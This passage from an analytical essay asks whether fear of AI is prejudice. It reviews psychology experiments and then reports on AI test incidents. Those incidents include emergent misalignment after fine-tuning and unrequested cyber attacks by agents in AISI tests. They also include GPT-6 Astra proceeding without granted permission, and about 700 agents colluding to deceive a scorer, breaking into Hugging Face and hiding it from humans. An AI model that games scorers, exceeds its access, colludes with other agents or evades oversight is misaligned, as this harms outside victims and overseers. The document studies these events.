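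Some of the conflict may come from Tom's starting point. A man of very low intelligence might seem dangerous because he could cause accidents, in which case a cleverer Tom would seem safer, as he did in 1a. The studies with a sudden rise in intelligence also draw attention to the change itself, and people may find any drastic change alarming.

Myers and Everett suggest another explanation. Intelligence may have opposing effects on fear, because it makes an agent seem more able to do harm but also makes people expect better motives. In the earlier formula for the probability of harm, participants would be raising the chance of success and lowering the chance of harmful aims. Suppose someone thinks a breakthrough triples an AI's chance of success. If they also think it halves the chance of harmful aims, the probability of harm rises by half. If they think it cuts the chance of harmful aims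 to a quarter of what it was, the probability of harm falls by a quarter. Fairly small differences in what people assume about aims could therefore reverse the result.

### What people expect intelligence to bring

In the last three studies, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation to find out what sort of goodness people had in mind. Moral competence is the ability to understand moral norms, predict when an action will have good or bad results, and explain why it was right or wrong. Moral motivation is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair, which a confidence trickster may have little of despite being morally competent.

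Participants expected greater intelligence to bring both. In Study 2b, OmegaAI's breakthrough raised ratings of its moral motivation by d = 1.07, compared with 0.56 for Tom, even though the text defined intelligence only as skill at reaching goals. In Study 3, participants rated the expected change directly and gave Tom and OmegaAI similar increases in motivation (0.89 and 0.92).

Most participants evidently did not reason like believers in the orthogonality thesis. Their answers are still consistent with it, because they said what they expected of one agent and the thesis concerns only what is possible. Some evidence supports their expectation for humans, since the Swedish conscripts with higher test scores had fewer convictions for violence.

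Myers and Everett accept that the more capable AI systems now in use tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to the safety training that developers add, and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for that training. Crediting intelligence is a mistake only if the training accounts for most of the agreement, and the experiments provide no evidence on whether it does.

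In Study 3, people who expected a larger rise in moral motivation expected a smaller rise in danger. Ten more points of expected motivation on the slider went with about 3.6 fewer points of expected danger, while expected moral competence was not significantly related to expected danger. This supports the idea that people worry more about what an agent wants than about what it understands. But the result appeared only when the researchers included both expectations in the same analysis, and it was only just significant (p = 0.038). It is also a correlation, so someone who already disliked the sound of OmegaAI might have rated it lower on motivation and higher on danger without basing either judgement on the other.

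In the same study, participants thought that greater intelligence would make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous. These judgements are compatible, since a family may trust a strong dog with the children more than a weak and nervous one, and still know that the strong one could do more damage.

### The man who took a pill

The engineer from the other city was always gifted, or became so over years of school and work. Tom's case is importantly different because he had very low intelligence until he swallowed a pill, which soon made him more intelligent than any human has ever been.

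Greater intelligence made Tom seem more dangerous only in Studies 1b, 2b and 3, the three that include the pill. In the other two, he was simply a very intelligent man, and people rated him less dangerous than an unintelligent one in 1a and about equally dangerous in 2a. This is fairly good evidence that people do not fear others merely for being clever. The 0.29 and 0.20 therefore do not show that people fear gifted colleagues.

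Because of the pill, Tom's ability has an artificial cause, arrives suddenly and goes beyond the human range. Participants might fear any of these, or possible side effects. OmegaAI's breakthrough raises fewer such concerns, since people expect AI to improve through advances in machine learning. A participant who found the pill sinister would rate Tom's new intelligence as more dangerous for a reason that doesn't apply to OmegaAI.

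*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments in which people read short stories about brain implants that improved memory, general intelligence or emotional stability, then gave their moral reactions. People generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment or raised someone to the best human performance, but were more opposed to implants that raised someone to superhuman levels. The implants were artificial in all three cases, so people do not seem to object to an implant merely because it is artificial.

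Ability beyond the human range matters more, but the experiments cannot show whether it would matter without the implant. A fair comparison would need a person born with a superhuman memory. The participants also judged whether the implants were acceptable and fair, and how human the recipients seemed, rather than how dangerous they would be. People can disapprove of an enhancement, such as an athlete's drug use, without fearing the person who uses it.

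Myers and Everett note that the implant studies linked superhuman ability to immorality and a loss of humanity, whereas their own participants expected a brilliant AI to be more moral. They suggest that enhancing a human offends people's sense of purity and naturalness, while a machine does not. Koverola and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, or who held moral values typical of conservatives, tended to condemn such technology more, while people who knew more science fiction were more accepting. But disgust at implants cannot be the whole explanation, because participants expected Tom's moral motivation to improve even though his enhancement was also artificial.

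People also resist enhancement when deciding for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026) reproduces the summary of a survey experiment with 5,556 Americans. About 53% would adopt the enhancement technology described to them. Calling it enhancing instead of restorative lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. About 28% would not adopt it however great the benefit. The effect of the wording is modest, and a person may decline an enhancement without fearing other people who have one.

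These findings give limited support to Hanson's charge that fear of AI is partly prejudice. If some people recoil from a human mind enhanced beyond the usual limits, the same reaction could affect how they judge a mind that was artificial from the start. But the researchers did not compare the two reactions in the same people, and Tom's case suggests that they may not occur together.

### Robots that look like people

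Researchers who study robots ask more directly about threat and distinguish two kinds. A realistic threat endangers human jobs, resources or safety, while an identity threat undermines the feeling that humans are unique. Psychologists first used both ideas to study how ethnic and national groups regard each other.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, made four short documentary-style films and randomly assigned 311 Americans to watch one each. Two films included an interview with the Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that copies its engineer's appearance. The other two included an interview with NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. Viewers heard either that such robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or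 only that they could do these things. They then rated how threatening robots in general were, from 1 to 7.

| Robot in the film | Kind of threat | Outperforms humans | No comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Jobs, resources and safety | 4.88 | 4.33 |
| NAO | Jobs, resources and safety | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Android | Human identity | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| NAO | Human identity | 3.65 | 3.74 |

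Superior ability made robots seem more threatening to viewers who had seen the android, but made no significant difference for those who had seen NAO. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected the information about ability to matter on its own, and it did not. Myers and Everett cite this experiment among studies in which more competent machines are more threatening, which oversimplifies the result.

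Support for public spending on robotics research followed a similar pattern. Among viewers of the android, support averaged 5.12 on a ten-point scale for those who had heard that robots outperformed humans and 5.94 for those who had not. Among viewers of NAO, support was higher for those who had heard this (5.85 versus 5.21), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

People found the android the more threatening of the two even though it looks more like them, which counts against the idea that prejudice against AI is simply a fear of the unfamiliar. One explanation is what researchers quoted by IEEE Spectrum call the threat to distinctiveness hypothesis, which holds that robots resembling humans blur the boundary that makes humans a distinct category. The reaction could still be prejudice, because human groups can also resent the outsiders who resemble them most.

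This experiment supports only limited conclusions. It used only two robots, which may differ in friendliness or creepiness as well as in likeness to humans, and the combination of appearance and ability explained about 2% of the variation in reported threat. The questions about realistic threat also cover job losses, which a person can expect from a machine that has no aims. The findings about appearance may not apply to AI software used in an office, since it has no face to unsettle people.

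Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether people accept robots less when the robots seem autonomous. According to the summary by Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, people felt more negative about dealing with autonomous robots than with non-autonomous ones, and a sense of realistic and identity threat accounted for the difference. A machine that acts without supervision has more chances to do harm, so people who are warier of it are responding to something relevant to danger. It is harder to say the same of people who are warier of a robot because it has a lifelike face.

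### Concern for AIs and fear of them

A person could also fear AI systems while believing that they deserve protection, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples of American adults, a total of 3,500 people, in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Among respondents, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% a ban on sentient AI.

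Both moral concern for AIs and the sense that they were a threat rose between the two years. This is some evidence against the view that fear of AI goes with contempt for it, but it does not refute that view, because concern and fear may have grown in different people. Settling the question would require checking whether the individuals who were more afraid of AIs also had less moral concern for them, as Hanson found in his conversations.

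Support for a ban is a poor measure of fear. Someone might want to ban smarter-than-human AI to protect their job, or ban sentient AI because they expect people to mistreat it. The survey also had no matching question about humans, such as whether to ban genetically engineering children to be much cleverer than their parents. The 2023 interviews took place between April and July, when ChatGPT was only months old, and opinion could have changed a lot since then in either direction.

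Ladak and colleagues studied which features of an AI make people care about it. They showed 1,163 Americans pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. The beings varied in 11 features, and each participant saw seven of them. The researchers varied the features at random, which let them estimate the effect of each one. Every feature, including intelligence, made harm seem more wrong. The strongest effects came from a human-like body and from what the researchers call prosociality, which covers expressing and recognising emotions, cooperating with humans and acting on moral judgements.

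Philosophers would be uncomfortable with both results. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people who imagine strange beings in detail find that bodies do not matter, but the participants, who read only a few lines about each being, gave great weight to a human-like body. They also cared more about beings that behaved well, even though a human who commits murder keeps full moral status. Ladak and colleagues suggest that because people often see AIs as threatening, they may reserve the highest moral concern for AIs with good intentions. If so, ordinary people do not separate a being's moral worth from the danger it poses as clearly as the middle position does, and an AI that frightened them might also lose their sympathy.

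### The missing experiment

All these studies show what makes people say they are afraid, but not whether the fear is fitting, that is, whether its object is dangerous. OmegaAI is a character in a story a few sentences long, and participants' ratings cannot reveal what it would do. Real AI systems would be no more dangerous if every participant had rated OmegaAI at 7 for danger.

An experiment could come closer to settling whether people fear an artificial origin as such by varying origin and capability separately while keeping aims and power the same. Four groups would each read about a different newcomer to an office: an ordinary engineer who was born and grew up among people, a gifted engineer with the same background, an AI system of ordinary ability, or an AI system of superior ability. The text would state as certain that the newcomer had the same aims in every version. Each newcomer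 would work only in that office, have the same passwords and no copies, and be equally easy for a manager to stop. The gifted engineer and the superior AI system would be equally capable, and nobody would take a pill to enhance their ability.

Studies 1a and 2a have the basic design of this experiment, with a human and an AI at two levels of intelligence. But they compare very low intelligence with extremely high intelligence, while the question here is about ordinary colleagues and more capable ones. Participants also have to guess the newcomer's aims and power. A participant who imagines OmegaAI running in a thousand data centres and Tom sitting in a kitchen is comparing agents that differ in power as well as origin.

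Suppose that the new experiment gave these average ratings of danger, which are invented:

| | Ordinary ability | Superior ability |
|---|---|---|
| Born and raised | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Artificial | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Superior ability adds 0.2 for the person and 1.0 for the AI. The difference between these two increases is called the interaction:

(3.4 − 2.4) − (2.0 − 1.8) = 0.8

A positive interaction would mean that people mind superior intelligence more in an AI than in a human. If the AI's ratings were 2.4 and 2.6, the interaction would be zero. People would then distrust the AI 0.6 points more than the human at either level of ability, so its superior intelligence would not explain the extra distrust.

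To see how much of the fear depends on guesses about aims and power, the researchers could repeat the experiment without describing either. Suppose the gap between the superior AI and the superior person was then 2.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the table. The descriptions would have removed 1.2 of the 2.6 points, or a little under half. If they removed the whole gap, people would be treating origin only as a clue to aims and power.

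Any remaining gap could reflect prejudice, but it could also arise because participants doubted what they had read about the AI's aims, which they may know are hard for experts to establish. The researchers would therefore have to ask what each participant thought the newcomer wanted, and how sure they were. Even then, some people might repeat what the text said while doubting it.

Such an experiment would need more people than most existing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of δ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each of the four groups needs about (5.6/δ)² people. An interaction of 0.3 would require roughly 350 per group, or 1,400 in all. Study 2a had about 88 per group, so it could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.6 or more. It found no significant difference between the effect of intelligence on fear of Tom and its effect on fear of OmegaAI (p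 = 0.063), but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Extra groups of participants could read about an emulation of a woman's brain or a genetically designed woman, to separate the different things that "artificial" covers. Researchers could also compare reactions to a woman who slowly became brilliant through an implant with reactions to one who did so overnight. If people feared the emulation as much as the AI, their fear would be more about substrate than training history, although the emulation's aims would be much easier to guess.

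Participants also risk nothing when they rate imaginary colleagues. Myers and Everett propose watching how people behave in games that require trust, where a participant who claims to be unafraid could lose money by being wrong. Yogeeswaran and colleagues note from earlier work that people can get used to an android's strange appearance after a few encounters, so ratings based on a single film or paragraph may reflect a first impression that would fade within a week of working together.

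## Evidence from tests and incidents involving AI systems

Ratings of OmegaAI measure what people imagine an AI would do. Developers and government institutes have recorded what real AI systems did when they had a chance to misbehave. If capability alone made AI systems threatening, more capable systems should generally behave worse. If training history matters more, systems of similar capability should behave very differently after different training.

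### One model, two trainings

The best evidence about training comes from experiments that change only the last step of a model's training. In this step, called fine-tuning, developers train an existing model a little further on new examples. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Some gave malicious advice or claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

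Models trained on the same sort of insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the requests in the examples said that the code was for a class on computer security. What the models learned apparently depended on whether the answers looked like an attempt to harm the user.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports rates for a similar experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data and compared it with the original model.

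| | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
| Score on a test of honesty under pressure | 56.3% | 46.2% |

The two versions have the same size and design, and differ only in the last part of their training. This fine-tuning may have changed the model's abilities slightly, but training on bad investments is unlikely to have made it much more capable. A difference in capability therefore can't plausibly explain the change from 0 to 40.7%.

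The researchers partly reversed the damage without retraining the model. They shifted its internal activity, while it was answering, in a direction associated with honesty that they had found in the original model. Misaligned answers fell to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with the other, and the honesty score rose above the original model's.

Earlier training matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model might answer one question badly and another well. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would be bad. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

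These experiments give the engineering firm reason to be less reassured by an AI system's good record at work if its developer has since fine-tuned it. If the woman from the other city took a short course in selling dubious investments, her colleagues might think less of her, but they would not expect her to start supporting the enslavement of humanity. This reason for caution comes from how developers make and modify AI systems, not from how capable the systems are.

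The researchers chose harmful training data on purpose and measured answers to questions rather than actions, so the rates do not estimate the chance that an ordinary AI system is misaligned.

### Larger models and consistent mistakes

An agent can go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving erratically. The AI system at the firm would be making a consistent mistake if it sent every planning application to the same wrong council, but if it chose a different wrong council each time, it would be hard to say that it was aiming at anything.

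Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance (the erratic part) rather than bias (the consistent part). The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

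The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a hypothetical small model has an error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a hypothetical large model has an error of 0.20, 70% of it from variance. The erratic part falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but incoherence rises because the consistent part falls much further, from 0.20 to 0.06.

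Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, greater capability would not make the single-minded agent of the paperclip stories more likely. But a model's wrong answer about chemistry is weak evidence about its motives, even if it gives that answer every time. The models tested were also much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. An erratic system with access to a power station could still do a lot of damage without pursuing any goal.

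Incoherence may not be unique to machines either. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. The rankings are only impressions, but those that the first group considered more intelligent tended to strike the second as more incoherent.

### Moral judgement and size

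The participants who read about OmegaAI expected greater intelligence to make it more moral. Some evidence supports this expectation for moral judgement, but not for conduct.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 configurations of language models with human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each scenario, the car cannot avoid killing someone and the respondent has to choose whom. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how much each factor influenced a model's choices, which gave nine numbers m₁ to m₉, and compared these with the human numbers h₁ to h₉. The distance between model and humans is

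D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Larger models were closer to humans. If S is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, then D was roughly proportional to S^−0.10. A model ten times as large would have

10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79

times the distance, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models on this scale. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to humans, especially if they were small.

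A model's choices can become closer to human choices without becoming more moral. People in the original experiment tended to spare characters of high social status, so a model could come closer to them by giving more weight to status. Size is also a rough measure of capability, and Takemoto had to use estimates for models whose developers keep their size secret.

The study also doesn't show what size alone would do, because Takemoto preferred models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Models without such training often gave unreliable answers. In the earlier *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) compared 52 models and found that newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to humans than older ones. Many models also put far too much weight on particular principles.

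The larger limitation is that these models only gave answers about what a car should do. In Myers and Everett's terms, those answers are at most evidence of moral competence, not moral motivation.

### Unrequested attacks in tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. Such tests ask an AI agent to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. Some agents also acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and was not aware of any real-world harm.

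Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the reported cases. The institute had made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. His comment is fair about the agents' opportunity, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders, and a human employee with a similar opportunity usually wouldn't.

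AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation before its release. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software that the victim relies on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for Astra.

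According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software security company Socket, Astra also created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without a human granting it.

Astra is much better at cyber tasks than Sol, so this is the most direct evidence that conduct becomes more threatening as capability rises. But the percentages measure completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. The table gives two hypothetical explanations that would produce almost exactly the same results.

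| Explanation | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is only more skilful | Sol | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
| | Astra | 30% | 97% | 29.1% |
| Astra only tries more often | Sol | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| | Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |

The first explanation is that Astra is as inclined to attack as Sol but better at it, and the second is that it is equally skilful but more inclined to attack. Astra is more dangerous in both cases, but only the second would mean that its aims or restraint had become worse. Even then, the cause might be its training rather than its greater capability, because OpenAI did not make Astra just by making Sol more capable.

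OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical. As Socket points out, the rating refers to what the model is able to do. A model with no tendency to cause harm could therefore get the same rating.

### Twelve hundred agents

The best-documented case of AI systems getting out of control occurred in the same month as AISI's earlier tests. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each an independent copy of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

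OpenAI had unintentionally included many impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw could not be used to break in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

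The agents soon worked out the answers and could have passed by submitting them. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Hundreds of them therefore began working on ways to deceive the scorer. Some came to think that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold clues to how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in attacking the company, breaking into parts of its systems and copying some private data.

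METR's investigators also had access to the agents' written reasoning. The agents evidently did not lack moral competence, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access), although the agents were by then using a system they had broken into.

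The agents also acquired login details, internet access and control of other machines, sometimes with no definite plan for using them. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, even from agents that only want to pass a test. But survival also comes early on Bostrom's list of useful means, and a number of agents accepted experiments that might end their own runs because the results could help others. An agent that believed it had already failed its task had little to gain by continuing.

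In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we get. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue an unwanted goal together for days. This counts against the more comforting reading of Hägele and colleagues' results. However, they had also recommended more research on systems that earn rewards in unintended ways, as the agents did here.

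### Did the agents act as a bloc?

Barnett doubted that AIs would unite against humans because they wouldn't necessarily think of themselves as a group. The agents on the message board had different tasks, and no human had told them to cooperate. Yet they called one another peers and referred to themselves as a collective. They divided the work, passed on notes before their runs ended, and did very little free-riding. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack started quickly joined in.

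None of them told a human. METR found between three and six cases of an agent considering it, and none that went further. With the independent 2% chance of informing from the earlier example of a conspiracy, the probability that 700 recruits would all keep quiet is

0.98^700 ≈ 0.0000007

or about one in 1.4 million. So either these agents were much less likely to inform than that, or their decisions were not independent. Both are probably true. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents also had no obvious way to report anything, and some of those that thought of it gave this as their reason.

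The incident is weaker evidence for a conflict between AIs and humans. The agents cooperated because they had the same problem, and they were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to evade human detection, though it could not rule out stronger cases. The agents also clashed with each other. Some ignored requests to wait, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing messages to prove who had written them.

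Barnett also argued that an AI trained to catch deception has no strong reason to side with the deceivers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the model that reviews risky actions in its products on records of the attack, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But METR's investigators had problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the records because there was far too much material to read, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

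Barnett may still be right that being artificial does not by itself make AIs allies. In this case, copying, a shared problem and a way to communicate were enough to make them allies. If seven hundred human strangers took the same impossible exam, they might also share answers, but a few would probably report it to the examiner.

### What the training rewarded

OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained for persistence and working with other agents, among other things. Training also taught it unintended behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI's review of one training run that contributed to the model found that agents increasingly explored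 systems they were not supposed to touch. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more frequent, though the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same.

The fact that 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model does not show that it was more inclined to attack than Sol. If 95% of all the agents had been copies of it, the two models would have been equally inclined. But METR's data allow a rough comparison among the agents that found the message board. Its search for these agents turned up 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 copies of Sol. If about 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, then

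35 / 122 ≈ 29% of the Sol agents joined the attack, and 665 / 1,074 ≈ 62% of the others did.

This suggests that training made a difference between two models of similar size. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 5% is approximate and the two sets of agents may have had different tasks, starting times or budgets.

Circumstances mattered at least as much. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task from the unsolved set was therefore

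(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board if they had longer to work. And in later tests, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company gave its models the instructions and software that it uses in its products. Neither the length of a task nor a page of instructions changes what a model was trained to be.

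Capability was still necessary, since a much weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face however long it tried. But judging from the records, capability acted together with particular training, impossible tasks and poor containment. Someone who knew this would learn little more from the fact that the agents were artificial, as one would expect from the idea of screening off.

Most of the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the attack as a rare accident that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI also set the scope of METR's inquiry, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Until they do, the training explanation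 is plausible and well supported by OpenAI's own records, but not independently confirmed.

### A person in the same position

The agents were being tested and had less freedom than a citizen who decides to commit a crime. OpenAI had told them to break into software, switched off safeguards to measure their full ability, and unintentionally given many of them unsolvable problems. They had no supervisor to consult and no normal way to resign. The company's staff had better opportunities to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted them to earlier activity of the same kind, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

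Nobody seems to have put people in a comparable position. For a fair comparison, researchers might recruit 1,000 human security testers and give each a break-in task that was secretly impossible. The testers would have several days, a shared noticeboard and no supervisor, and some would discover that they could get into another company's computers. Fewer than 700 would probably do so, since they could go to prison and would have careers to lose. The researchers would have to remove those risks to find out whether the human testers were more scrupulous, and no ethics committee would allow that.

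Selection is a further problem, because people document an attack in far more detail than an agent that finds its task impossible and stops. The independent report on this attack runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The share of agents that joined the attack also depends heavily on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them joined. Among agents that had already been active on the message board for several hours, over 90% did. The lower figure includes thousands of agents that may never have found the board, so it is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they had. The higher figure describes agents that had already spent hours alongside others looking for ways to cheat.
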